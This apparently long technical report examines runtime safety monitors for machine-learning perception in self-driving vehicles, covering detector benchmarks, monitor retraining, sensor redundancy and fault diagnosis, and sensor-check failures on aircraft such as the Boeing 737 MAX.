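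Terrosi and colleagues' monitor also used braking distance, and its coverage still fell to 57%, so a physical rule is not enough. The guarantee also has to include detecting the obstacle in time, and the van has to stay within the conditions where the guarantee applies. An updated AI can take the van outside those conditions. If it learns to drive faster past parked cars, more pedestrians will step out when the van is already too close to stop, and coverage will fall even though the monitor's proof is still valid.

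### Retraining the monitor as well

Supporters of designed-in monitoring would update the monitor along with the AI. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers rebuild the monitors and revise the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe) whenever they retrain the model.

One example is a network that reads road signs. Developers add varying amounts of haze and blur to ordinary images and measure the network's accuracy at each level. They label the images "normal" where accuracy is above 70%, "reduced speed" between 40% and 70%, and "stop" below 40%. A second network then learns to predict the label from the image. The labels describe one version of the sign reader, so they go out of date when it changes, but developers can produce new ones automatically by running the same images through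 the new version.

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) automates the search for a monitor's weak spots. The monitor reads messages from the perception, prediction, planning and control software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, and predicts whether the car will crash within three seconds. A search program runs new simulated scenarios, concentrating on areas where the monitor's predictions were wrong, and retrains the monitor after every ten scenarios.

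With the threshold set to allow false alarms in about 5% of safe frames, the initial monitor recognised 47% of the dangerous frames in a motorway scenario and 76% at an intersection, compared with 32% and 53% for the best existing methods. Five rounds of retraining raised the monitor's figures to 54% and 78%. The gains were larger in crashes that the initial monitor had missed, where the share of dangerous frames it recognised rose from 25% to 40% on the motorway and from 35% to 47% at the intersection.

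The motorway gain is less impressive than it looks, because the initial monitor's score varied by about eight points between training runs and retraining on randomly chosen scenarios already brought it to 51%. The false alarm rate is also far too high for automatic braking, since it would mean a false alarm every two seconds at the van's ten checks a second.

Apollo stayed the same throughout, so Cheng and colleagues showed only that a monitor can improve at watching a fixed system. Their method could plausibly help after an update, but they didn't test that. A direct test would be to install a new version of Apollo, measure how much accuracy the old monitor loses, and count how many simulated scenarios it needs to recover.

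Terrosi and colleagues leave open what happens if developers retrain both parts and use the monitor's alarms to train the AI. The AI would learn to avoid the hazards that the monitor recognises, but the alarms would not help it avoid those the monitor misses. The car might well become safer, but the monitor's coverage could fall even faster than it did in their experiment.

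## Whether monitors work better with access to the AI's internals

Each time developers retrain an AI, they may have to repair or rebuild any monitor that reads its internal activity, as Duan's experiments with language models showed. That work is only worthwhile if such a monitor catches more mistakes, or raises fewer false alarms, than one that treats the AI as a black box. It did in some experiments, but in others the difference was small, and in a study of aircraft landings the internal monitor did worse than guessing once the images became noisy.

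### Three ways to detect a likely mistake

The simplest detectors look only at what goes into the network and what comes out. An image classifier usually ends with a list of probabilities, one for each category, that add up to 1. Let pₖ(x) be the probability it gives to category k for image x. The detector takes the largest of these as the network's confidence and raises an alarm if

max pₖ(x) < threshold

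If the van's classifier gives 0.55 to "cyclist" and 0.40 to "pedestrian", and the threshold is 0.7, the monitor raises an alarm because the highest score is below the threshold. Researchers call this highest score the softmax response, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) still lists it as a standard baseline. The deep ensemble, a variant that needs more computation, trains several networks, averages their probabilities and applies the same rule to the average.

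A detector can also read the activity inside a finished network. Dario and colleagues used a box monitor, which engineers build by running the training images through the network and recording the values e₁, e₂, … just before its output. They keep only the values from correct detections, sort them into groups, and note the lowest and highest value of each number in each group. In service, the monitor accepts a detection only if, for at least one group,

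lowestᵢ ≤ eᵢ ≤ highestᵢ for every i

With only two values, each group would be a rectangle on a sheet of paper, and a point outside all the rectangles would trigger the alarm.

The remaining approach is to train the network to report its own doubt. SelectiveNet, which learns to classify and to decline at the same time, comes from Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*. Its early layers feed both a classifier and a "selection head", which produces a number g(x) between 0 and 1. The network answers if g(x) is at least 0.5 and otherwise declines. A network rewarded only for avoiding errors would decline almost everything, so the developers set a target share of images that it must answer, and training minimises

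error on answered images + 32 × max(0, target share − share answered)²

A third part of the network must classify every image during training, and its errors are given the same weight as the expression above. Without this part, the network would focus on easy images before it had learned useful features. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes a related method, Deep Gamblers, which adds a "decline" category and uses its probability as the measure of doubt.

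### What training for doubt adds

Geifman and El-Yaniv compare SelectiveNet to a student who must answer only five of ten exam questions and so studies only the five easiest topics. They tested SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A network that had to answer every time was wrong on 6.79% of test images. When the network could decline a fifth of the images, the error rate on the rest was 1.05% using the softmax response and 0.86% using SelectiveNet.

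That is an 18% improvement, but only 15 fewer errors in 10,000 images. The original network gets 679 of the images wrong. The add-on rule, which declines 2,000 images based on ordinary confidence scores, removes 595 of those errors and leaves 84. SelectiveNet, with its special training, leaves 69. Both methods also decline about 1,400 images that the network would have classified correctly.

Even the extra 15 may have little to do with the selection head. In later experiments, declining images based on the classifier's own scores worked better than using a separate selection mechanism, for every dataset and every share of images answered, and required no extra computation. Training a network with the option to decline seems to have improved its classification rather than its ability to detect its own errors.

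A larger comparison, OpenOOD, points in a similar direction. It tests how well detectors recognise out-of-distribution inputs, here images of things outside the classifier's categories. The first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), found that methods requiring special training generally did no better than methods added afterwards. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) then compared about 40 methods, using CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

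Each score below is the percentage chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50. "Similar" images are unfamiliar ones that are hard to tell from familiar ones.

| Best detector of each type | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, very different | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, very different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added later, reads outputs only | 88.1 | 91.2 | 77.1 | 89.6 |
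| Added later, reads internal activity | 90.6 | 93.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Built in by training | 92.7 | 96.7 | 76.5 | 92.2 |

Built-in detectors did better than the others on the small images but worse on the large ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that special training needs larger models or more time to work on ImageNet. That seems plausible, since for some of these methods they only briefly trained a finished network further. Reading internal activity helped a good deal with very different images but added only about one point on similar ones, which are probably closer to what a van would get wrong. The table also makes the detectors that read internal activity look better than they are as a group, because it shows only the best of them. Two others did about as well as guessing on the similar ImageNet images.

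The highest score on those images, 82.2, came from an add-on detector that read the internal activity of a network trained on altered copies of its images. That training had made the network a better classifier. A team that controls the training therefore has an advantage, but according to both OpenOOD and the work on SelectiveNet, it may do best to use that control to train a better network and add the detector afterwards.

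### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

OpenOOD scores detectors on how well they recognise unfamiliar images, but a safety monitor needs to recognise wrong answers. In 2023 Guérin and colleagues argued that researchers had been treating these as the same problem. The van's network might correctly detect a pedestrian in a carnival costume it has never seen, yet miss an ordinary grey car at dusk despite having trained on thousands of them. An alarm about the pedestrian would be false, while failing to raise one about the car could lead to a crash. Ferreira and colleagues, whose survey Guérin co-wrote, therefore recommend judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they detect.

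Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and otherwise altered pictures of familiar things to OpenOOD's ImageNet test. Most detectors then lost more than ten points on unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones. The detectors tended to flag a blurred dog as unknown, although the classifier should still call it a dog.

In an early benchmark that did count wrong answers, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021), Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues compared three monitors on 79 sets of test data. One monitor read the images, one the network's internal activity and one its outputs. The researchers found no statistically significant difference among the monitors and concluded that none was more accurate than chance. On ordinary traffic signs, adding any of the three made the system worse because the monitor cancelled so many correct answers. The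 network was tiny by current standards, with about 100,000 parameters, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

Dario and colleagues' 2026 framework makes the distinction explicit by giving each kind of monitor its own job:

- An operational domain monitor checks whether the system is being used in the conditions its designers intended.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data, without consulting the network.
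- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that this particular network is wrong, using its internal activity or its outputs.

The landing experiment used three kinds of monitor. The network learned to find runways by training on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and the test images showed 79 other runways. The domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with a permitted approach path. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training set. The box monitor read the network's internal values.

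The combined result, about half the errors caught at a high cost in false alarms, hides large differences between the three monitors:

| Monitor | Network errors caught | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same percentage in both columns. The two monitors that used no information from the network were barely better than chance at detecting its errors, though this test is less fair to the position monitor, which is meant to reject approaches outside the permitted path even if the network handles them well. The internal monitor caught about as many errors with less than half the false alarms. This is good evidence that access to internals helps, as long as the images are clean.

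### When noise affects the monitor too

Dario and colleagues then degraded the same images with blur, fog, excess brightness and random noise. Under the lightest noise, the network made errors on 32% of the images. The image-properties monitor caught all of these errors, but only because it rejected 99.8% of the images. The internal monitor caught 12% of the errors and rejected 17% of the correct images, so its alarms were slightly worse than random. Under the heaviest noise, the internal monitor caught 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct images.

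Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's close ties to the network, which make it sensitive to whatever disturbs the network. A more specific reason may be that this box monitor examines the values behind each runway the network has detected. If noise hides the runway and the network detects nothing, the monitor has nothing to examine and raises no alarm. In the van, a monitor of this kind could flag a doubtful pedestrian on the AI's list of objects but could not detect one missing from the list. A monitor that read the network's activity for the whole image might do better.

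The researchers recommend checking the input first and using the internal monitor only on images that pass. That makes sense for heavy noise, which the crude input check detects easily. It works less well for moderate frosted blur, where the network was wrong on 39% of images and each monitor caught only about 16% of the errors. The internal monitor, supposedly the subtler of the two, had the same weakness as the network on these images.

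### Robots that are about to fail

The most encouraging recent results for internal access come from research on robot arms. Vision-language-action models are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the pot on the stove", and produce the arm's movements. They often fail at tasks they were not trained on. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from the model's internal activity during successful and failed attempts and predicts failures on new tasks.

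The idea came from plotting this activity for ten simulated tasks. In failed attempts, the activity tended to end up in the same region of the plot, whatever the task. In one attempt, the activity stayed outside that region until the robot dropped a pot, then entered it.

In one version of SAFE, a small network reads the model's last layer at each step and turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running total:

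scoreₜ = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₜ

where q₁ is the number for the first step, and so on. The detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit that changes over time. The developers set this limit using successful attempts, so that no more than a chosen share of such attempts, perhaps 5%, would cause a false alarm. Strictly, this guarantee holds only if new attempts resemble the ones used to set the limit, which is doubtful for a new task.

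The researchers tested SAFE on several robot models in simulation, keeping some tasks out of the detector's training. They used the same kind of score as OpenOOD, here the chance that the detector rates a failed attempt higher than a successful one. On the unseen tasks, this version of SAFE averaged 78.0 over four combinations of model and simulator. The best detector that used only the model's actions and worked in all four combinations averaged 70.8. That detector sampled ten possible actions from the model at each step and measured how much they differed.

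Detectors that used only actions nevertheless scored higher in two of the four comparisons, by 85.3 to 84.5 and by 75.2 to 73.3, but they were slower in both. Generating ten actions instead of one made one model take 1.5 times as long and another 2.2 times as long, whereas SAFE added less than a millisecond. Access to internals therefore improved accuracy on average, though not in every comparison, and made detection much faster.

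The team also collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a real robot arm. SAFE again performed best, followed by a simple distance measure that used the same internal activity. The test left out the slower detectors that compare many actions, so it provides little evidence on whether detectors with internal access are more accurate than those.

### The price of access

Developers can let a robot arm drop a pot thirty times to teach its detector what failure looks like, but for a delivery van they would need to simulate the crashes. *SAFE* leaves open whether its detectors would still work in reality after training in simulation. The box monitor avoids this problem because it learns only from correct detections.

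A more basic problem is that a detector cannot recover information the network has discarded. This would also limit the novelty detectors the National Academies want, if those detectors relied on the features of the component they monitor. A lidar monitor has blind spots too, but they differ from the network's.

How well internal detectors work also depends on the type of network. In OpenOOD, the two best add-on detectors for a conventional image network became markedly worse when Zhang and colleagues moved them to transformers, a newer design, even though the transformers were better classifiers. Other detectors improved. A team that replaces its network may therefore need a different detection method, not just new settings for the old one. Detectors also vary in speed and storage. Some OpenOOD detectors took almost no extra time, while others made processing an image many times slower or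 had to store data from many training images.

Internal access can still be useful, but these drawbacks suggest using it alongside a monitor with its own sensor and rebuilding the internal detector as part of each network update. Developers who buy a closed network from a supplier may only be able to monitor its inputs and outputs.

### From wrong images to accidents

These scores are hard to convert into an accident rate because most of the tests treat each image separately, while crashes depend on how errors follow one another. Suppose each obstacle is in view for three seconds and the van processes ten images a second. If the network misses an obstacle in 6 of the 30 images, scattered at random, the planner still receives 24 detections. If the network detects four obstacles out of five in every image but misses the fifth in all 30, the van may hit that one. The error rate on an image benchmark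 would be 20% in both cases.

SelectiveNet declined a fifth of the images to get its result on CIFAR-10. At that rate, a monitor on the van would raise two alarms a second. It could wait for several alarms in a row before braking, but the benchmarks don't show whether false alarms come singly or in long runs.

Failures are also much rarer in service than in most tests. Suppose a detector recognises 80% of failed attempts and raises a false alarm in 20% of successful ones. In a test where half the attempts fail, as in the real-arm data for SAFE, four out of five alarms are correct. If only one trip in a thousand would end in a failure, about one in 250 alarms is correct.

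Studies of simulated driving count driving failures instead of errors on images, so their measurements are closer to accidents. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that calculates where a car could be in the next moments and looks for near misses. It then tries small variations of each near miss to see if any leads to a failure. In the CARLA simulator, Foresee exposed 38% more failures than a leading failure predictor and more than twice as many as random testing, and it was faster than both. It worked on both end-to-end driving networks and systems made of separate parts.

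Foresee forecasts the car's movements, so its success suggests a good predictor of failures doesn't need access to the AI's internals. But Naziri and Stocco used it to choose tests before release, not to trigger the brakes. A simulator can also supply the exact position of every road user, while a monitor in a real van has to estimate positions from sensor data. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) does use information from inside the AI, predicting failures from measures of the network's uncertainty. In principle, uncertainty could rise before the car has done anything dangerous. But a forecast of the car's path could reveal a coming collision even if the network's output is wrong and its uncertainty is low.

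A fair comparison for the van would run both kinds of predictor and the lidar monitor on the same driving network and the same simulated trips. Terrosi and colleagues' method of replaying crashes with a monitor switched on would show how many crashes each monitor prevents. The trips that ended safely would also need replaying, to count the needless stops.

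## What a new sensor adds to the work of verification and self-checking

A monitor with its own sensor can collect information that the AI's network discards, so adding another sensor could make the delivery van safer. Suppose its engineers add a radar, which sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. Radar works in the dark and works well in bad weather, so it should detect some obstacles that the cameras and the lidar miss. But radar also has its own faults, and the engineers have to find a way to detect each one.

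### The new work

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of cameras, lidars and radars by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. For the van's radar, the engineers would have to deal with at least the following:

- Calibration. The software must know exactly where the radar points. If a bump turns it by 1 degree, an object 50 metres ahead appears almost 0.9 metres to one side, which can move a parked car into the van's lane. Heat can also shift the calibration, so a single check at the factory isn't enough.
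- Timing. The radar needs the same clock as the other sensors. If its readings are 0.1 seconds old and both the van and an oncoming car are doing 50 km/h, the car appears 2.8 metres from its true position.
- Blockage. Water or dirt on the radar's cover can weaken the signal. A blocked radar and an empty road may both produce no detections, so the van needs another way to tell them apart.
- New fault cases. Radio waves that bounce off several surfaces can create ghost objects, and other vehicles' radars can interfere. Two sensors that each either work or fail have four possible combinations, and a third sensor makes eight, even before anyone considers partial faults.
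- Training data. If the radar feeds the AI, the network needs recordings in which all the sensors covered the same scenes at the same time. The van's old recordings contain no radar data.
- Retesting. A different list of objects changes what the planner does, and so which hazards reach the monitor. The old coverage figure may no longer apply.

Some checks on the radar are easy, such as whether its readings are within a plausible range and arrive often enough. Comparing the radar's readings with another sensor's takes more work. Schwenger gives the example of an aircraft that measures its height with both sound and air pressure. To convert the pressure reading to a height, the software also needs the pressure and temperature at sea level. A comparison rule can filter out momentary glitches by waiting for three disagreements in a row. At ten readings a second, the two extra readings take 0.2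 seconds, during which the van travels nearly 3 metres.

A new sensor also adds paperwork. The safety-case templates of Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) have separate arguments for a learned sensor, for the combined performance of that sensor and a monitor, and for later changes to the system.

### How separate sensors could cut testing

All this work might still be worthwhile if the radar made the van much easier to test. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) made that case for Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The paper's target was fewer than one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours, which by the 3/λ rule would take 3 billion failure-free hours to show directly.

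They proposed three subsystems, which separate teams could develop using different sensing technologies. Each subsystem decides whether the current situation is dangerous, and the vehicle follows the majority. Let p be the probability that one subsystem misses a danger in a given hour. Suppose also that any two of them miss together at most c times as often as they would if their failures were unrelated:

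P(two given subsystems both miss) ≤ cp²

The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems do. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is at most 3cp². The same reasoning applies to ghosts, which can make the vehicle brake hard for no reason, and adding the two gives

P(dangerous mistake) ≤ 6cp²

If c is 1, p must be about 1.3 in 100,000 to meet the target, and showing this takes about 230,000 failure-free hours. Engineers can test all three subsystems on the same recorded hours and replay the recordings after a software update.

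The van has three subsystems so that they can vote. With two, it could brake when either detects a danger, which would make misses rare but roughly double the false alarms, or only when both do, which would have the opposite effect.

The argument then depends on the size of c. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it should be small because different sensors have different weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, and irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there, so the two wouldn't make the same mistake.

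This argument is based on how sensors work, not on measurements, and the part about fog is doubtful. Perception Simplex estimates that dense fog cuts a lidar's range to a hundredth of normal, so the lidar would miss distant objects too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a sensor affected by fog would make the vehicle drive slowly. That helps if the sensor can detect when it is impaired, and engineers would have to build and test that self-check as well.

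### When a few failures share a cause

A calculation with two channels shows how much independence matters. If each fails dangerously in one hour out of 10,000 and the failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour with a probability of

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Now let 1% of each channel's failures come from something that disables both, such as a power fault or slush across the front of the van. The probability becomes

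0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁶

Joint failures are now a hundred times as frequent, and the shared cause accounts for almost all of them. Making each channel ten times as reliable would cut joint failures with unrelated causes to a hundredth of their current rate. But if the shared cause still accounted for 1% of each channel's failures, the total rate of joint failures would fall only to a tenth.

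This is a problem for the 6cp² bound because c isn't a constant. It is about 100 in the example, and it rises as p falls if the subsystems still share 1% of their failures. At the p of 1.3 in 100,000 that seemed sufficient, c would be almost 800. Each subsystem would then need about 180 million failure-free hours to meet the target. That is still a seventeenth of the hours the direct test needs, but no company is likely to drive that many between updates.

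The calculation also assumes that no failure carries over from one hour to the next, although a misaligned radar may go unnoticed for weeks. If a failure lasts d hours before anyone notices, the other channel has d hours in which to fail, and the joint rate is about 2p²d. For failures that last 100 hours, that rate is 2 in a million per hour, even if the channels share no failures. Poor self-checks on the radar can therefore remove as much of the benefit as sharing 1% of its failures with the lidar.

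### What would count as evidence of independence

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), who also derived the 3/λ rule for failures per kilometre, worked out the consequences for testing. They measure dependence by ρ, the correlation between two channels' errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. For small p,

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Their most favourable estimate for testing a perception system directly was 1.5 trillion labelled images, at a cost of more than a trillion euros. Two independent channels would reduce the number of images to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between the channels would raise it to 37 billion.

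Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation between sensor failures is low enough takes about as much data as testing the joint failure rate directly. For the van, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the radar's failures coincide with a lidar failure, the team would need to observe about 300 radar failures, with the lidar working every time. At one radar failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 3 million hours. Testing directly for a joint failure rate below one per million hours also takes 3 million hours.

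The team could collect failures faster by driving in fog and slush, or by deliberately corrupting the sensor data. Those tests are worth doing because they may reveal shared causes nobody had thought of. But they will produce the same proportion of joint failures as normal service only if they have the same mix of conditions. A convincing case would also need design evidence, such as separate power supplies, separate clocks and training data from different sources.

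Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations far above 0.01. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday photographs, and recorded how often both networks got the same image wrong. With shared training data, the correlation was 0.71 for the letters and about 0.74 for the photographs. Separate training data lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65, while changing the network's design made almost no difference. Training two networks to make different mistakes reduced the correlation for letters to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

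A further experiment imitated separate sensors by having five networks each view three-dimensional digits from a different angle. The average correlation dropped to about 0.25. All five networks were wrong together about 3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% if networks with the same individual error rates had been independent. Some digits were presumably hard to read from any angle.

The digit experiment used toy images, and a camera and a radar differ much more than two views of a digit. Their correlation, ρ, could well be lower, but the saving is at most about 1/ρ. Even a correlation of 0.1, less than half the average in the digit experiment, would limit the saving to a factor of about ten.

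### When one network combines the sensors

The saving also depends on where the software combines the data. If each sensor has its own network and the van merges their results afterwards, engineers can test the channels separately and then allow for correlation between them. If one network takes in all the sensor data at once, it has only one output, so Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that engineers can only test it directly. Adding the radar to such a network may make the van drive better, but it doesn't reduce the testing.

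Sensor fusion can improve detection in difficult conditions. Possenti and colleagues list designs that keep working with degraded inputs, but note that these hide the problem without identifying the faulty sensor. The van's radar might deteriorate for weeks while the fused output looked normal, and the fault might only show on a foggy night, when the network depended on the radar.

Fusion can also rely too heavily on the new sensor. One textbook method weights each measurement by one over the square of its typical error. If the camera's distance estimates are typically off by 3 metres and the radar's by 0.5, the radar gets 97% of the weight. A fault that shifts the radar's reading by 6 metres then shifts the combined estimate by 5.8, and the camera alone would have given the van a better estimate. A learned network has no such visible weights, so engineers have to corrupt or remove the radar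 data and count the extra mistakes to find out how much the network depends on it.

Researchers have mostly done this kind of test with cameras and lidar. One benchmark that Possenti and colleagues describe applies 27 artificial corruptions to object detectors, including simultaneous noise in both sensors, but it has no radar. Another study used radar only as a fault-free reference for diagnosing the other two. To fill the gap, Possenti and colleagues released software that can inject 94 kinds of fault, 26 of them in radar, at four levels of severity. They demonstrate the faults on recorded drives but don't measure how much the faults degrade any fused network's performance.

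For the van, the useful experiment would compare the new network with the old one, which had no radar. The team would run the new network with clean radar data, with each radar fault at each severity, and with no radar data. Wherever the new network did worse than the old one, adding the radar would have introduced a hazard that the monitor would have to catch.

### Finding the faulty sensor

Keeping the sensors' results separate also lets the van compare them while it drives. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) adapted a method computer scientists developed to find broken processors. They draw the system as a graph, with a node for each module and a link between two modules if a test checks whether they agree. Diagnosability is the maximum number of simultaneous faults that the system can always locate from the test results.

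With only a camera and a lidar, there is one link. If the camera reports a pedestrian and the lidar doesn't, either the camera has produced a ghost or the lidar has missed someone. The test reveals a fault but not which sensor has it. A radar adds two more links, and each single fault now produces a different pattern:

| Faulty sensor | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
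| None | agree | agree | agree |
| Camera | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Lidar | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Radar | agree | disagree | disagree |

The table gives the wrong diagnosis if two sensors fail in the same way. If the camera and the lidar both miss the pedestrian, they agree with each other and disagree with the radar. That matches the last row, so the monitor identifies the radar as faulty when it is the only sensor that is right.

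In general, a system of N modules can always locate up to κ faults if it meets three conditions:

1. N is at least 2κ + 1, so that the working modules outnumber the faulty ones.
2. At least κ other modules test each module.
3. For every whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, any group of N − 2κ + q modules has tests that reach more than q modules outside the group.

Under the first condition, locating one fault requires three sensors and locating two requires five. The second condition means that adding sensors isn't enough by itself. Antonante and colleagues give the example of five modules in a ring, each of which tests only the next one. Five modules would be enough to locate two faults, but this ring can locate only one because only one other module tests each of them.

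The conditions assume that a working module always tests another correctly. Real comparisons are less reliable, because bad timing may cause a disagreement and a slowly drifting radar might pass most individual comparisons. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) addresses lasting faults with a method that records how often each sensor misses objects over many cycles and compares that with a fault-free baseline. The method was designed for overlapping sensors that watch a road, and it assumes only one is faulty.

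### The simulator experiments

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, tried the method on Baidu's Apollo software in a driving simulator. Apollo had separate obstacle detectors for camera, lidar and radar, and a fusion module that merged their results. Every 0.3 seconds, the monitor compared each pair of the four outputs for three kinds of fault: a missed or ghost object, a position error of at least 2.5 metres, and a wrong type of object. That makes 18 tests, twice as many as there would have been without the radar. The position test would fail for the oncoming car whose radar reading is 0.1 seconds old, even though the radar had measured its position correctly.

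The number of faults the monitor could always locate depended on how reliable the researchers assumed the tests were. It was five if every test failed whenever either output was wrong, and three if a test might pass when both outputs were wrong in the same way. If a test might pass whenever anything was wrong, the monitor was not guaranteed to locate any faults.

Guarantees aside, the best method used examples to learn how often each fault occurred and how reliable each test was. In scenarios such as an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, it was right about whether each possible fault was present 93.3% of the time. A much simpler rule, which always attributed the fault to whichever of the two modules the designers trusted less, reached 92.4%. Both percentages overstate how well the methods detect faults, because most of the possible faults are absent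 at any moment. The learned method found only 67% of the faults that were present, and about one in seven of the faults it reported was false.

The simple approach, which raises an alarm after any failed test, was better at deciding whether anything was wrong. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the learned method, which sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. A monitor that only has to brake may therefore need no diagnosis. Diagnosis matters more if the van is meant to keep driving without the faulty sensor.

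In a new scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, and the monitor raised the alarm 7.2 seconds before the car hit the deer. The car was travelling at 8.4 metres per second and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. The alarm lapsed for a few metres as the car approached, because the deer had left the radar's field of view and the camera and lidar both missed it. With no disagreement between the sensors, the tests passed. In ten further runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, and there were no false alarms. The monitor never controlled the brakes, so the experiment shows only that there was time to stop.

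### Where to connect the radar

The team has the least work to do if the radar feeds only an add-on monitor. The AI doesn't need retraining, and the existing evidence about it remains valid as long as the new hardware doesn't disturb it. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, allows for this arrangement in its design for a taxiing aircraft, where the monitor can receive data from redundant sensors. One failure the paper studies is a camera lens partly covered by dirt or an insect, which would probably not affect a separate sensor elsewhere on the aircraft.

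The team would still have to calibrate the radar, check it for blockage, and test the AI and the monitor together. It should also limit its claims for the monitor. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) points out that a monitor simpler than the main system can detect only some of that system's perception errors. A radar monitor that reliably catches missed vehicles could be well worth having even if it can't recognise a cyclist's hand signal.

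If the radar feeds the AI's fused network and the monitor relies on that network's output, the radar adds to the verification work. The team has to collect new training data, retrain the AI and measure the monitor's coverage again. The van may drive better, but the engineers still don't have a second channel to test, and a radar fault can now cause errors in both the AI and the monitor.

A monitor that shares the AI's sensors can still benefit from the radar if the software keeps a separate list of objects for each sensor, as Apollo does. With three lists, the monitor can usually identify which sensor has failed and let the van continue more slowly without that sensor. A team could even add such a monitor late if the lists are available on the van's network. The monitor still cannot detect anything that all three sensors miss, and two sensors with the same fault can outvote the third. The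 van should therefore brake when only the radar reports an obstacle close ahead, even if the other two sensors outvote it, and the team has to accept the resulting false alarms.

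## Sensor failures that self-checks missed: cases from aircraft and cars

Two faulty sensors outvoted a correct third one on an Airbus A320 in 2008, and seven people died. Checks on sensors also failed on the Boeing 737 MAX, on an Airbus A330 and, according to the US road safety regulator, on Teslas. The functions that went wrong on the three aircraft used hand-written rules rather than machine learning, so investigators could say exactly which rule failed and why. Tesla's driving software uses machine learning, and the check that should detect poor camera visibility seems to use it too.

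All three aircraft cases involve the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Small vanes on the outside of the fuselage measure the angle by turning with the airflow.

### Boeing 737 MAX: two sensors fitted, one in use

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, the engine housings generate lift, which made the controls feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that tilts the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS works much like a monitor with a recovery function, because it acts automatically when a reading exceeds a threshold.

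The aircraft has a vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. The original version also required the high g-force of a hard manoeuvre before it would activate. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and dropped the g-force condition there. It also raised the largest tail movement in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so a single faulty vane could now trigger a much stronger response.

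Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard. Regulators accept a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. They limit catastrophic failures to once in a billion flight hours and don't allow any single fault to cause one. The lower rating allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor.

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the basis for that rating in 2019. Boeing had put pilots in a simulator, moved the tail as MCAS would, and watched how they responded. It had not simulated a false angle-of-attack reading, which would also have set off the stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. Pilots facing all of this at once may take much longer to find the cause. Boeing assumed that they would start to respond within three seconds. In that time MCAS, moving the tail at 0.27 degrees a second, would shift it 0.8 degrees. If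 the pilots did not respond, MCAS would move the tail 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. If they corrected the movement, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

The pilots' displays were meant to show an alert if the two vanes differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert did not affect MCAS, and on most MAX aircraft it didn't work, because an error in the display software made it work only on aircraft with an optional gauge. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and decided to postpone the fix until a later software update.

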